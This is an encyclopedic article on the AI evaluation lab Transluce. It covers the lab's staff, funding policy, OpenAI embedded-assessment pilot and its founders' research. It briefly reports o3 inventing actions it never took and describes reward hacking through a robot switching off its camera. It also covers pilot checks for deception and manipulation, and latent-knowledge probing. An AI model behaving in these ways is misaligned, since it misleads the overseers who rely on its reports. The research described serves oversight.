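# The people of Transluce: the founders' research backgrounds and the research staff

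## Transluce and the people who work there

Transluce is a nonprofit research lab in San Francisco that studies how AI systems behave and why. Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, and Sarah Schwettmann, a researcher from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), launched it in October 2024. It had 20 employees in mid-2026, according to its entry on the recruitment site Built In. Its staff write software for examining AI models, release tools openly, and apply them to models sold by companies such as OpenAI. Its most widely used product is Docent, which helps people search the long records that AI systems produce while working through a task. On a fundraising page from around the end of 2025, Transluce reported that more than 25 organisations had used Docent, including Anthropic, Google DeepMind, government evaluators and the investment firm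 Bridgewater.

In the letter announcing the lab, Transluce's founders argued that companies building AI cannot be the main judges of its safety, because their commercial interests conflict with that role. They planned to build tools in public, try them first on models that anyone can download, let outsiders check the results, and then take the methods to companies and governments. Some of this has happened. The lab tested OpenAI's o3 model before its release in 2025 and reported that o3 tended to make up actions it had never taken. It has also worked as a contractor to the European Union's AI Office. It founded and chairs the AI Evaluator Forum, a network of outside evaluators whose publications appear on Transluce's *Governance* page. In December 2025 the forum issued AEF-1, a standard that sets the minimum access, transparency and independence for outside evaluations. In September 2026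 it published an open letter, with more than 200 signatures, calling on all frontier AI companies to let independent evaluators work inside them.

### Some basic ideas

Most of the systems Transluce studies are language models. A language model is a program that takes in text and computes how probable each possible next word is. (Strictly, it works with tokens, which are often only parts of words.) The program writes whole answers by picking a likely word, adding it to the text and repeating the process.

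The computation depends on billions of adjustable numbers, called the model's weights, that nobody sets by hand. During training, a computer runs the model on an enormous amount of text, compares its predictions with the words that actually came next, and adjusts every weight slightly to make the right word more probable. Fine-tuning is further training of a model that already works, using a smaller and more carefully chosen set of examples or a score for each answer. Companies use it to turn a text predictor into an assistant, and researchers use it to make a model good at one narrow job. Ted Sumers, a researcher at Anthropic, told Chicago Booth's magazine that this process is more like growing a plant than constructing a building. Developers can know the training procedure without knowing what the model has learned.

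Inside the model, the weights connect a great many neurons, which sit in layers. A neuron is a very simple unit. In its basic form it takes numbers x₁ to xₙ from the layer before, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the results, and passes the sum through a fixed function f:

a = f(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b)

Here b is another adjustable number, and the output a is the neuron's activation. A single activation means nothing to a human reader. Interpretability is the study of what happens inside a neural network, including its activations, and how that produces the network's outputs.

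A reader who commented under Transluce's launch letter had asked Llama, a downloadable language model from Meta, how many times the letter r occurs in "berry", and Llama answered zero. Using Transluce's interface for looking at neurons, the reader found active clusters related to currency and Indian cities, apparently because "Rs" is also an abbreviation for rupees. When the reader suppressed those neurons, Llama gave the right answer, two. One anecdote is weak evidence, since suppressing neurons can change an answer for reasons other than the one the investigator has in mind. But much interpretability research uses the same method, in which researchers work out what some neurons respond to, then interfere with them and see whether the output changes as expected.

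Other research measures what a model does without examining its internals. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, so that different models face the same test. Agents are harder to test. An agent is a language model with access to tools, such as a web browser or a command line. The model writes a command, ordinary software carries it out, and the result is added to the model's text before the model writes the next command. OpenAI calls the software around the model a "harness" and points out that an agent's performance depends on both. A low score may therefore come from a weak model or from a faulty test. According to Transluce's *Welcome to Docent*, one of the product's main uses is helping people find out which.

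### The founders and the staff

Steinhardt is Transluce's chief executive. He studied at MIT as an undergraduate and earned his PhD in computer science at Stanford University under Percy Liang, according to SCAI's *Jacob Steinhardt* (2025), a profile for an AI conference in Singapore. Hertz Foundation's *Jacob Steinhardt, PhD* also lists a 2012 fellowship and a role as technical adviser to Open Philanthropy, a large charitable funder. He worked at OpenAI too, as a postdoc according to LawZero's *Jacob Steinhardt* and as a research scientist according to SCAI. He was an assistant professor at Berkeley by 2023 and, according to SCAI, an associate professor by April 2025. He has researched robustness, measurement and forecasting.

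The idea behind Transluce predates the lab. In 2023 Steinhardt received a fellowship for a project to build AI systems that help people understand other AI systems, according to Schmidt Sciences' *Jacob Steinhardt*. Schmidt Sciences later funded the lab as well. In *Our Purpose*, as it stood in June 2026, Transluce thanks Schmidt Sciences and Halcyon Futures for their support. In November 2026 Steinhardt was both a Berkeley professor and the lab's chief executive, according to *Transluce*, a page from MATS, a programme that pairs newcomers to AI safety research with mentors.

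Schwettmann, the chief scientist, did her PhD in brain and cognitive sciences at MIT with Josh Tenenbaum, who builds computational models of human thought, and Antonio Torralba, who works on computer vision. In 2024 she was a postdoctoral research scientist at CSAIL, MIT's computer science and AI laboratory, according to *Sarah Schwettmann*, a profile from Rising Stars, a scheme for early-career academics. At CSAIL she introduced automated interpretability agents, language models that use tools to design and run experiments on another model to explain it. Transluce credits her with founding two earlier nonprofits. MATS still listed her as chief scientist in November 2026.

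Four researchers sign many of the lab's reports alongside the founders, but the evidence that they still work there is better for some than for others. According to a personal page from before Transluce, Kevin Meng studied at MIT, did research there on editing facts inside language models, and ran a small database company at the same time. *Introducing Docent* (Meng, Huang and colleagues, March 2025) presented the lab's tool for reading agent records, and lists Meng as first author and a contact address at Transluce. Whether Meng was still on the staff in late 2026 is uncertain.

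Daniel D. Johnson was a researcher at Transluce as of June 2026, by Johnson's own account. Johnson graduated from Harvey Mudd College in 2018, spent a year at the self-driving car company Cruise, and worked at Google Brain and Google DeepMind from 2019 to 2024. Johnson's PhD research at the University of Toronto was on how to get models to accurately report their uncertainty.

Dami Choi joined Transluce before the lab was public, in August 2024 according to *Dami Choi CV*. The CV also lists a year as an AI resident at Google Brain (2018–19), doctoral study in Toronto from 2019, and the six-month Astra Fellowship in early 2024. Choi and Johnson were both on the staff at the end of 2025, when they co-wrote *Predictive Concept Decoders* (Huang, Choi and colleagues, 2025), a report on reading models' internal states. Hugging Face's *Transluce* page listed Choi as a member in July 2026, though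 such lists can include people who have left.

Neil Chowdhury is a member of Transluce's founding team. After graduating from MIT, Chowdhury worked on safety at OpenAI for the models GPT-4o and o1. MATS listed Chowdhury as a member of Transluce's technical staff in August 2026 (*Neil Chowdhury*) and still listed Chowdhury as one of the lab's three mentors in November.

Around the end of 2025, Transluce named Conrad Stosz as its head of governance. Stosz began as a machine learning engineer, later worked on AI policy in the White House, Congress and the Department of Defense, and led the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Transluce's advisers at that time included Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern neural networks, and Percy Liang, Steinhardt's doctoral supervisor.

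### Earlier links between them

Several of these people had worked together, or with the same colleagues, before the lab existed. The closest connection is between Schwettmann and Chowdhury, who wrote four papers together in 2023 and 2024, most of them on interpretability. Schwettmann and Meng had both worked with David Bau, an interpretability researcher. Bau co-wrote one of those four papers, a 2023 benchmark for interpretability methods, and two papers with Meng on model editing in 2022 and 2023.

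Johnson and Choi have a similar connection through Toronto. Chris Maddison and David Duvenaud supervised Choi's doctorate, and both co-wrote Johnson's 2024 paper on uncertainty (see Johnson, in *Research*). Johnson's third co-author on that paper, Daniel Tarlow, had written with Choi and Maddison in 2020. Choi and Johnson also started at Google Brain as AI residents, Choi in 2018 and Johnson in 2019.

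Liang, who supervised Steinhardt at Stanford, advises Transluce. Liang, Steinhardt, Schwettmann, Chowdhury and Johnson co-wrote the lab's first paper on investigator agents, which are language models that learn to write prompts that bring out a given behaviour in another model. Liang is also one of the researchers whose public endorsements Transluce cites to donors. These endorsements are informed, but they come from people with close ties to the lab.

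### Money and former employers

A lab that assesses AI companies will tend to hire people who have worked at them, because much of the expertise is there. Steinhardt and Chowdhury both used to work at OpenAI. Johnson spent about five years at Google, and Choi worked there twice.

According to Transluce's *Independence and Transparency Policy*, last updated on 3 November 2026, 6% of the lab's 2025 revenue came from the personal holdings of OpenAI employees and 32% from those of Anthropic employees, all as unrestricted gifts. None of the year's revenue came directly from AI developers as organisations. The figures cover only people who worked for a developer when they gave, so they exclude gifts from anyone who had already left. Around the end of 2025, about 20% of the lab's funding was earned income, presumably from customers other than the big developers.

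Under the policy, Transluce refuses money that would give a funder editorial control or rule out a line of research. It holds no equity in AI developers. It may sell evaluations to them if it discloses the payment, but it had not done any paid evaluations by November 2026. Staff, board members and contractors must report possible conflicts of interest. Anyone who works for a developer, or who has a significant financial interest in one directly or through a spouse or dependent, may not evaluate that developer's systems.

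Past employment alone does not trigger this minimum rule, although shares kept from an old job could. The lab can also recuse people on other grounds or put extra scrutiny on their work, at its own discretion. Steinhardt and Chowdhury both signed the 2025 report on o3, which was unflattering to their former employer and drew press coverage. This is a little evidence against the worry that former staff are lenient toward the company. It does not show whether the lab's choice of what to investigate is affected by getting so much of its money from people at the companies in question.

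Anthropic's employees gave more than five times as much as employees of OpenAI, a direct competitor, so a critic could suspect Transluce of being lenient towards Anthropic or harsh towards OpenAI. To address this, the policy requires Transluce to disclose, with each evaluation of a particular system, funding from the developer, from its immediate competitors and from the employees of either.

### The OpenAI pilot

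An agreement with OpenAI, announced in November 2026, is a harder case for these rules. Transluce said on 13 November, in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, that some of its staff will work at OpenAI's offices for six weeks from early December. They will judge how well OpenAI's internal tests catch deception, manipulation and reward hacking (scoring well on a task by exploiting flaws in how it is marked). On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named Transluce as one of four assessors, with Apollo Research, Goodfire and METR.

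Transluce takes no payment for the pilot, while OpenAI covers the cost of computing and supplies devices and workspace. The assessors get access to a handful of models, at least one of which OpenAI uses only internally. They can read the models' raw chains of thought, which are the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. They can also review selected tests, a large number of transcripts from earlier runs, and safety documentation. They can ask for more, and OpenAI decides whether to provide it. Transluce has promised to publish its requests and say which ones OpenAI declined.

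OpenAI must also approve each member of the embedded team, and can screen them for problems with security, confidentiality or conflicts of interest. It sees the report before publication and may request redactions of intellectual property and other non-public information, so readers may be unable to see the evidence for some claims. Transluce otherwise keeps editorial control, and can say publicly if the restrictions significantly affected its conclusions. Neither organization pays the other, so the redaction right does not break Transluce's rule against funders having editorial control.

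The ban on publishing results about internal-only models seems the more serious limit. If the assessors find a problem only in a model that OpenAI has not released, they cannot tell the public. The complete findings go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, and Transluce can also take disputes over access or redactions to that committee. The committee is independent of OpenAI's management, but Transluce counts the OpenAI Foundation as part of the developer under its policy.

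The programme as a whole drew criticism because Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised in September that outside evaluators would get "employee-like access". Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, told NPR (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026) that the assessors' access was very narrow, that only two of the four groups seemed free to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that such arrangements have no standards yet and that it expects to deepen them over time. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz was milder in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), welcoming the programme and the choice of assessors but judging that it did not meet Altman's pledge.

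Transluce had already conceded in its own announcement that the access was not comparable to an employee's. Its pilot is also shorter than Apollo Research's, which involves sending six people for four months. Transluce and OpenAI intend to follow the Transluce pilot with a fuller assessment and broader access in early 2027, but they have not settled the details.

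## Jacob Steinhardt's work on robustness, measurement and forecasting

Steinhardt has published on topics ranging from altered pictures of digits to crowd forecasts of exam scores. Most of this work addresses the difficulty of knowing how an AI system will behave in cases people cannot check one by one.

### Concrete Problems in AI Safety

While he was a doctoral student at Stanford, Steinhardt co-wrote *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016), an early attempt to turn worries about AI accidents into ordinary research problems. He and his co-authors defined an accident as unintended harmful behaviour that comes from poor design, and described five problems using the example of an imaginary office-cleaning robot.

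Two of these arise when designers give the robot the wrong goal. If it earns reward only for cleaning fast, it may knock over a vase in its way (a negative side effect). If it earns reward for seeing no mess, it may switch off its own camera (reward hacking). Scalable oversight is a problem when the goal is right but impractical to check often. The robot should throw away sweet wrappers and keep lost phones, but it cannot ask the owner about every object. The last two problems concern learning. The robot should try out ways of mopping without putting a wet mop into an electrical socket (safe exploration). Habits it learned in an office may also be dangerous on a factory floor (distributional shift).

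None of these has an easy fix. Penalising the robot for any change to the room would protect the vase, but it would also give the robot a reason to stop people from changing things. Designers could instead compare the result with what would have happened if the robot had done nothing. But suddenly doing nothing can be unsafe, for instance when the robot is carrying a heavy box.

The paper proposes experiments but reports none, so its contribution was mainly a list of problems and a vocabulary for them. One of those problems, reward hacking, is among the behaviours that Transluce's staff will look for in their pilot at OpenAI. Steinhardt was the third of six authors, after the two lead authors, Dario Amodei and Chris Olah, who contributed equally.

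### Certified defences

In a harsher version of distributional shift, someone chooses the unusual inputs to cause mistakes. Researchers found in the 2010s that changing a picture too slightly for a person to notice could make an accurate image classifier fail almost every time. Others proposed defences, but new attacks soon broke many of them. A certified defence is meant to end this cycle. It comes with a proof that no attack within a stated limit, including one nobody has invented yet, can succeed on a given picture.

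Raghunathan, Steinhardt and Liang (2018), in *Certified Defenses against Adversarial Examples*, built one for small networks with a single hidden layer, meaning one layer of neurons between input and output. Their attacker knows everything about the network and may change every pixel, but each by at most a fixed amount ε. What they bound is the margin f, which is the network's score for a wrong category minus its score for the right one. An attack works if it pushes f above zero. For an original image x and an altered image x′:

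f(x′) ≤ f(x) + ε · max‖∇f‖₁

Here ‖∇f‖₁ adds up how steeply the margin changes with each pixel, and the maximum is taken over every image the attacker could produce. Suppose the margin starts at −3, the maximum is 20, and ε is 0.1. The attacker can raise the margin by at most 0.1 × 20 = 2, so it stays at or below −1 and the image is safe.

Some earlier defences reduced the slope only at the original image. The networks could still curve sharply just beside it, and attackers found images there that the networks misclassified. Using the maximum slope over the whole neighbourhood avoids this problem, but nobody knows how to compute it efficiently. Raghunathan and colleagues therefore replaced it with a simpler problem whose answer is at least as large. They let each hidden neuron respond fully, partly or not at all, even in combinations that no real image could produce. The new problem was still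 of a type known to be very hard, so they loosened it again into a semidefinite program, an optimisation over matrices that standard software can solve. Each step can only raise the bound, so the method may fail to certify a safe image but never certifies a vulnerable one.

The bound was too loose to be useful on ordinary networks, so Steinhardt and his co-authors added it to the quantity that training minimises. Each adjustment of the weights then also pushed down the worst-case damage. Solving a semidefinite program at every step would have been far too slow, but the program has an equivalent form, its dual, in which any setting of the variables gives a valid upper bound. The computer could therefore improve those variables gradually, alongside the weights.

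Steinhardt and his coauthors tested the method on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. The trained network misclassified 4.2% of unaltered test images. With ε at 0.1, a tenth of the range from black to white, the certificate guaranteed that no attack could push the error above 35%. A strong attack raised the error to about 16%, so the true worst-case error is between those two figures.

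An error of 35% is poor for reading digits, and the guarantee covers only one kind of change. A network of the same size that Steinhardt and his co-authors trained against known attacks made fewer errors under attack (11%), but they could prove almost nothing about it. Working independently, Zico Kolter and Eric Wong guaranteed an error of at most 26% on the same design and about 6% on a deeper network.

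Later that year, Raghunathan, Steinhardt and Liang (2018) extended the approach to deeper networks in *Semidefinite relaxations for certifying robustness to adversarial examples*. They obtained meaningful guarantees for three networks trained without regard to their certificate. Zhang (2020) showed in *On the Tightness of Semidefinite Relaxations for Certifying Robustness to Adversarial Examples* that their certificate is exact for one hidden layer under mild assumptions, but usually too cautious for several. Language models have dozens of layers, so the guarantees do not carry over directly to them.

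### Looking for what a model knows

Scalable oversight gets harder when the people checking a model's answers don't know the right ones themselves. A model that learns to imitate human text may repeat common misconceptions, and one that learns to please human raters may make errors the raters miss. *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns, Ye and colleagues, 2022), with Steinhardt as the last of four authors, tried to find what a model internally represents as true without relying on what it writes.

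Their method is called contrast-consistent search, or CCS. The researchers take a yes-or-no question, such as whether cats are mammals, and write it out twice, once with the answer "Yes" (x⁺) and once with "No" (x⁻). They record the model's activations for both versions. The two sets differ in an obvious and useless way, because one always ends in "Yes", so the researchers subtract each set's average to remove that difference. They then look for a direction in the activations, a weighted sum that they can convert into a probability p of being true:

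p(x) = σ(θ·φ(x) + b)

In this formula φ(x) stands for the adjusted activations, θ and b are the numbers to be found, and σ squeezes any value into the range from 0 to 1. Nobody supplies correct answers. The computer chooses θ and b to minimise the following loss, averaged over all the questions:

L = [p(x⁺) − (1 − p(x⁻))]² + [min(p(x⁺), p(x⁻))]²

The first term penalises probabilities that do not sum to 1. Answering 0.5 to everything would avoid this penalty, so the second term penalises probabilities near 0.5. Probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 give a loss of 0.01, while 0.5 and 0.5 give 0.25.

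Across ten datasets and five models, CCS was right 71.2% of the time, compared with 67.2% for the models' own answers. A similar probe given the correct labels reached 83.7%. The loss does not determine which end of the direction means "true", so the authors scored CCS with whichever labelling gave the higher accuracy.

They also tried to mislead the models by placing wrongly answered questions at the start of the prompt. The accuracy of UnifiedQA's answers fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while CCS on the same model stayed above 82%. Most of the models were not misled by this kind of prompt. The researchers also noted that correctly answered examples had much the same effect, so UnifiedQA's drop may have come from the unusual format rather than the wrong answers. They did not test CCS on models that were actively lying.

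Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) raised the main objection a year later in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*. They disputed the assumption that few features other than truth would satisfy the rule, since any yes-or-no property of a question can satisfy it. For example, the "Yes" version could get probability 1 and the "No" version 0 if the question contains the letter k, and the reverse if it does not. The two probabilities always sum to 1 and are always confident, so the loss is exactly zero and the formula cannot single out truth.

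Farquhar and colleagues also tested which feature the method finds in practice, since the proof doesn't establish this. The task was to classify film reviews as positive or negative, and they added "banana" or "shed" at random to the end of each prompt. Accuracy fell to chance, 50%, and many runs of CCS learned to separate banana from shed perfectly. In a more realistic version, the prompt mentioned that someone called Alice thought the review was positive or negative, and CCS learned to predict Alice's opinion.

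In their original experiments, Burns and colleagues also tried taking the direction along which the paired activations differ most, with no consistency rule, and got 70.1%. So most of the accuracy seems to come from pairing "Yes" and "No". *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) also traces the method's weakness to the pairing. Once researchers remove the yes/no difference, CCS picks up the next most prominent feature, which need not be knowledge.

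The objection seems decisive against using CCS as a lie detector, since a speaker's beliefs could be as prominent inside a model as the truth. But it does not show that the model lacks the knowledge. In the banana test, the reviews' real sentiment was still visible in the activations, though less prominent than the random word.

### MMLU

Steinhardt also helped create a test of what models know that AI developers widely adopted. *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2020) introduced the benchmark, now known as MMLU. It has 15,908 multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, ranging from elementary mathematics to professional law and medicine. Students collected the questions by hand from free online sources, including practice papers for real exams. The tester shows the model up to five solved examples and then a new question. The model's answer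 is whichever of the letters A to D it gives the highest probability.

Random guessing scores 25% on the test, and in 2020 most models did little better. The largest version of GPT-3 scored 43.9%, while the three smaller versions stayed near chance. UnifiedQA, a much smaller model fine-tuned on other question sets, did best with 48.9%. Paid online workers without special training scored 34.5%. The paper estimated expert accuracy at about 89.8%, partly from an educated guess.

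GPT-3's results were also uneven, ranging from 69% on US foreign policy down to 26% on college chemistry. It could correctly complete the rule for the order of arithmetic operations but then continue "(1 + 1) × 2 =" with 3. In some subjects, its average confidence differed from its accuracy by up to 24 percentage points.

Steinhardt shares credit for designing MMLU with six co-authors. Dan Hendrycks is listed first and Steinhardt last, a position that usually marks a senior researcher in this field.

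By 2023 GPT-4 scored 86.4% on MMLU, close to the estimated expert level. Some of the questions may have been in models' training data, since they came from public websites. Researchers also found errors in the answer key, so a model could only get a perfect score by giving some wrong answers. MMLU can still identify weak models, but it now does little to distinguish between the best ones.

### Betting on progress

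In August 2021, when the best models were still far below expert level, Steinhardt's group commissioned a contest to predict how fast they would improve. Between 60 and 70 forecasters on the platform Hypermind predicted the best scores on four benchmarks in June of each year from 2022 to 2025. There was $5,000 in prizes for each benchmark. One was MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems that Steinhardt's group had released. These were the results for the first year:

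| Benchmark | Skill | Forecast for June 2022 | Actual best score |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | Competition mathematics | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| MMLU | Academic and professional knowledge | 57.1% | 67.5% |
| Something Something v2 | Video recognition | 73.0% | 75.3% |
| CIFAR-10, adversarial | Recognising deliberately altered images | 70.4% | 66.6% |

The best MATH score in 2021 was 6.9%. The forecasters expected about 52% in 2025, which Steinhardt found surprisingly high at the time. Models came close to that score three years early. Robustness to altered images was the only area where progress was slower than forecast.

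The MATH result deserves some caution, because Google's Minerva model set the 50.3% record on the day of the deadline. Had it come out a day later, the forecasters would have looked too optimistic. But their MMLU forecast also missed badly. Steinhardt also paid Samotsvety, another forecasting group with a strong record, to forecast the MATH score for 2026, and the 2022 score was already around the 75th percentile of its range.

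Steinhardt then published his own forecasts for June 2023. The best scores were 69.6% on MATH and 86.4% on MMLU, at the 41st and 66th percentiles of his ranges, so he was neither far off nor overconfident. The crowd on Metaculus, another forecasting site, did slightly better, and Hypermind's forecasters again greatly underestimated the MMLU score, though two questions are too few to establish anyone's skill.

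### Teaching a language model to forecast

Human forecasts are slow and expensive, and few come with explanations. In *Approaching Human-Level Forecasting with Language Models* (2024), Halawi, Zhang and colleagues, including Steinhardt as last author, built a system to automate forecasting. They scored its forecasts with the Brier score, (f − o)², where f is the stated probability and o is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 70% scores 0.09 if the event happens and 0.49 if it does not, while a forecast of 50% always scores 0.25.

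The system works in four steps:

1. Search: a language model breaks the question into smaller ones and writes queries for news services. To simulate a real forecast, the system retrieves only articles from before a chosen date.
2. Summarise: GPT-3.5, a cheaper model, rates each article's relevance from its title and first 250 words. The system drops the weak ones, and GPT-3.5 summarises the rest. The 15 most relevant summaries go forward.
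3. Predict: GPT-4 restates the question, writes arguments for and against, weighs them and gives a first estimate. The prompt then tells it to check for overconfidence and consider how often such things have happened before.
4. Combine: the system collects six forecasts, three from standard GPT-4 and three from a fine-tuned version, and takes an average that limits the effect of outliers.

To train the fine-tuned version, the researchers generated 73,632 forecasts on older questions and selected from those that had beaten the human crowd. They threw out any that differed from the crowd by more than 15 percentage points, because the model might otherwise have learned overconfidence from bold guesses that happened to come true.

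On 914 questions from after the models' training data ended, the system scored 0.179 and the crowd 0.149. GPT-4 alone, without news, scored 0.208. Most of the improvement came from the news articles, since the system scored 0.186 without fine-tuning and 0.206 without fine-tuning or news. The system tended to hedge, rarely giving very low probabilities even when the evidence had become clear.

The system did beat the crowd, scoring 0.240 to the crowd's 0.247, when it forecast only early, with at least five relevant articles, and on questions where the crowd was unsure. Both scores are close to the 0.25 that a forecast of 50% on every question would get, so neither predicted these questions well. Averaging the system's forecasts with the crowd's, with four times the weight on the crowd's, gave a score of 0.146 over the full set. This small improvement on the crowd's own score suggests that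 the system's forecasts contained some information the crowd's lacked.

Newer models have closed most of the remaining gap with human forecasters. Lu (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters*, tested models on 464 Metaculus questions and found that the best appeared to beat the crowd but still trailed experts. *AI forecasting in 2026*, a synthesis of Metaculus's analyses, ranked bots ahead of the public, level with active forecasters and behind the best ones. The bots were nearly as accurate as Metaculus's community prediction, which combines its users' forecasts.

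### The GPT-2030 forecast

After results on the MATH benchmark surprised him, Steinhardt concluded that forecasting should generally rely on measuring how fast an ability has been growing and extending the trend, instead of on what feels reasonable. *What will GPT-2030 look like?* (Steinhardt, 2023) applies this method to a hypothetical language model of 2030.

*What will GPT-2030 look like?* also estimates how many copies of a model could run. Training takes so much computing power that anyone with enough to train a model can also run a great many copies of it afterwards. Steinhardt put the computing power used to train GPT-3 at about 3,400 years of work at human thinking speed. For 2030, his central estimate was 1.8 million years, with a range from 400,000 to 10 million. He expected each copy to work at about five times human speed, so together the copies could do that work in 2.4 months.

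He also expected the model to be better than most professional mathematicians at proving clearly stated theorems. Mathematics suits such a model because it needs only thinking and writing, and people can tell when a theorem has been proved. The US has only about 3,000 mathematicians, so Steinhardt estimated that the parallel copies could produce at least ten times the profession's annual output every few days.

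Steinhardt's forecast for machine learning research was more modest. He predicted that models would run experiments and write them up, while people chose the direction and judged the results.

He saw autonomy as the main limit, because the models of 2023 got stuck after a few thousand tokens of reasoning. His rough guess was that the 2030 model could work for several human-equivalent days before a person had to reset or steer it. That may be too cautious. The research group METR measures the length of tasks that agents can complete alone, based on how long the tasks take people. That length has doubled about every seven months since 2019, according to *Building technology to drive AI governance*, a 2026 essay from inside Transluce. If the trend continues, agents could manage month-long tasks within a few years.

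### The case for building oversight technology

In the GPT-2030 post, Steinhardt warned that such a model would be a powerful tool for cyberattacks and manipulation, and said that preparation should start at once. *Building technology to drive AI governance*, probably also by Steinhardt, recommends that technically skilled people build technology that makes oversight possible. The author argues that safety work inside companies does little to change commercial incentives, and that engineers who move into politics give up their main advantage.

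Steinhardt supports the argument with cases from other fields. Infrared imaging made methane leaks visible from space, which allowed the EU to require satellite-verified standards for fuel imports. Machines that simulate road resistance let regulators measure fuel efficiency repeatably, and the US based its efficiency standards on those measurements. Falling costs can matter as much as measurement. He thinks cheap solar and wind power probably did more to cut emissions than anything else, because clean energy no longer required people to act against their economic interests.

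For AI, this means public scores for behaviours such as flattery and deception, so that developers compete on them as carmakers compete on fuel efficiency. It also means evaluations that take less labour. METR often spends person-months on one set of tests, and Transluce built Docent partly to reduce that work. The author also suggests secure computing environments in which auditors could examine a model without being able to copy it, which would give companies less reason to refuse access.

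The comparison with climate has limits, and the author concedes some of them. Carbon dioxide was an obvious thing to measure, and AI has no clear equivalent. AI benchmarks can also lose much of their use quickly, as MMLU did when the best model came close to expert level within three years of the test's release. A commenter on the essay worried that when people ask a language model why it gave an answer, it produces more text, which may have no connection to what happened inside it. Better measurements of behaviour would not fix that, but research on models' internals might.

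The author's claim that the bottleneck is largely technical is harder to accept. Transluce already has tools for reading agent transcripts, but OpenAI decides which further material the assessors may see in Transluce's pilot there. Secure environments might make a company more willing to grant access, but it could still refuse unless a law required it.

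## Sarah Schwettmann's work on automating interpretability

Schwettmann studied human brains before turning to artificial networks. In both fields, researchers try to find out what activates a part of the system and whether the same thing would activate it in a different setting.

### How the brain represents mass

People can often judge from a short video whether an object is heavy. The brain might do this by recognising familiar patterns of movement, or it might estimate the object's mass and use it in something like a physics simulation. In *Invariant representations of mass in the human brain* (2019), Schwettmann, Tenenbaum and Kanwisher looked for evidence using fMRI, which tracks brain activity through blood flow.

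Six volunteers watched objects weighing 45 or 90 grams splash into water, land on a pillow or sit in front of a running hairdryer. The researchers trained a simple classifier to tell heavy from light using brain activity from two of these situations, then tested it on the third. It was right 64% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The amount of movement could not explain the result, because the heavy objects caused more motion in the water and on the pillow but did not move in front of the hairdryer.

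The classifier still reached 61% when another six people judged the objects' colour, and 60% in an experiment with 20 people that separated mass from friction and material. The signal was weak, but it appeared in 31 of the 32 participants. This result does not prove that the brain uses this information to reason about physics. Artificial networks are easier to test, because researchers can interfere with them directly.

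### MILAN

Hernandez, Schwettmann and colleagues built MILAN, a program that describes in words what a neuron in an image model responds to (*Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features*, 2022). Earlier programs chose from a fixed list of labels, so they could miss that a neuron responds to grass near animals but not to grass alone.

MILAN starts with the 15 images that activate the neuron most, with the responsible regions highlighted. Call this set E. The program then looks for the description d with the highest value of:

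log p(d | E) − λ log p(d)

Here p(d | E) is the probability that a person who saw those regions would describe them as d, and p(d) is the probability that a person would use d to describe an arbitrary neuron. To estimate both, the researchers collected about 60,000 descriptions from online workers, three for each of 20,000 neurons, and trained small networks on them.

Subtracting λ log p(d) favours descriptions that people rarely use, which tend to be specific. Suppose people would describe the highlighted regions as "animals" with probability 0.10 and as "grass near animals" with probability 0.06. On that basis alone, MILAN would choose "animals". But suppose people also write "animals" for 5% of all neurons, and "grass near animals" for only 0.05%. With natural logarithms and λ = 0.2, the value the researchers used, the scores are:

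- "animals": log 0.10 − 0.2 × log 0.05 = −2.30 + 0.60 = −1.70
- "grass near animals": log 0.06 − 0.2 × log 0.0005 = −2.81 + 1.52 = −1.29

The specific description now scores higher. It still has to fit the images, because if its p(d | E) were 0.03, it would score −1.99 and lose. The researchers kept λ small because the formula at full strength also penalises common words such as "the", which makes the descriptions clumsy.

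On four networks that the researchers left out of the training data, MILAN's descriptions were closer to people's than those of two earlier programs. Subtracting λ log p(d) raised the similarity score from 0.27 to 0.35 on one network but only from 0.30 to 0.31 on another, on a scale where identical texts score 1. MILAN also mislabelled unfamiliar objects, for example describing brass instruments as noodle dishes. *Interpreting Neurons in Deep Vision Networks* (2024) criticises MILAN as brittle outside its training data.

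The labels still helped the researchers repair a classifier that had learned to rely on text in its training pictures. When they deleted neurons that MILAN had labelled as responding to text, the classifier did better on pictures with misleading text.

A more basic problem is that MILAN does no experiments. If all 15 images show a man's chin above a bow tie, it cannot test whether the neuron responds to the chin or the bow tie.

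### FIND

An automated interpretability agent can investigate what a neuron does by choosing its own inputs. But its explanation of a real neuron is hard to grade when nobody knows the right answer. *FIND* (Schwettmann, Rott Shaham and colleagues, 2023), which Chowdhury co-authored, therefore introduced a benchmark of more than 2,000 artificial functions whose workings were known. The agent sees only each function's outputs for the inputs it supplies.

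A thousand of the functions work on numbers and a thousand on strings of letters. A smaller group imitates parts of a language model. To make these, the researchers instructed Vicuna, a language model, to act as a neuron that responds to a particular concept, or as a component that recalls a type of fact. Many functions have complications, such as random noise or a range of inputs where the normal rule does not hold.

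In one example, GPT-4 had to identify a function that gives high scores to words about road transport. It began with random words and got 0.98 for "car" and almost zero for "cat", "tree" and "house". "Bicycle" then scored 0.41 and "airplane" almost zero, so GPT-4 guessed that the concept was transport and tried other vehicles. "Bus" scored 0.98, "train" 0.13 and "boat" almost zero. After one more round, GPT-4 concluded that the function responds to ground transportation vehicles, which is nearly right but doesn't explain the low score for "train".

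The researchers scored the agent's answers in two ways. For functions involving numbers or strings, the agent wrote code that had to reproduce the function's outputs closely or exactly. For functions involving strings, concepts or facts, a separate language model read the agent's description and chose which of three examples matched it, so guessing would score 33%.

| Type of function | Example | GPT-4 agent's success |
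|---|---|---|
| Numbers | Multiply by one number, then add another | 33% (code) |
| Strings | "apple" becomes "elppa" | 23% (code), 82% (description) |
| Concepts | Words about road transport | 56% (description) |
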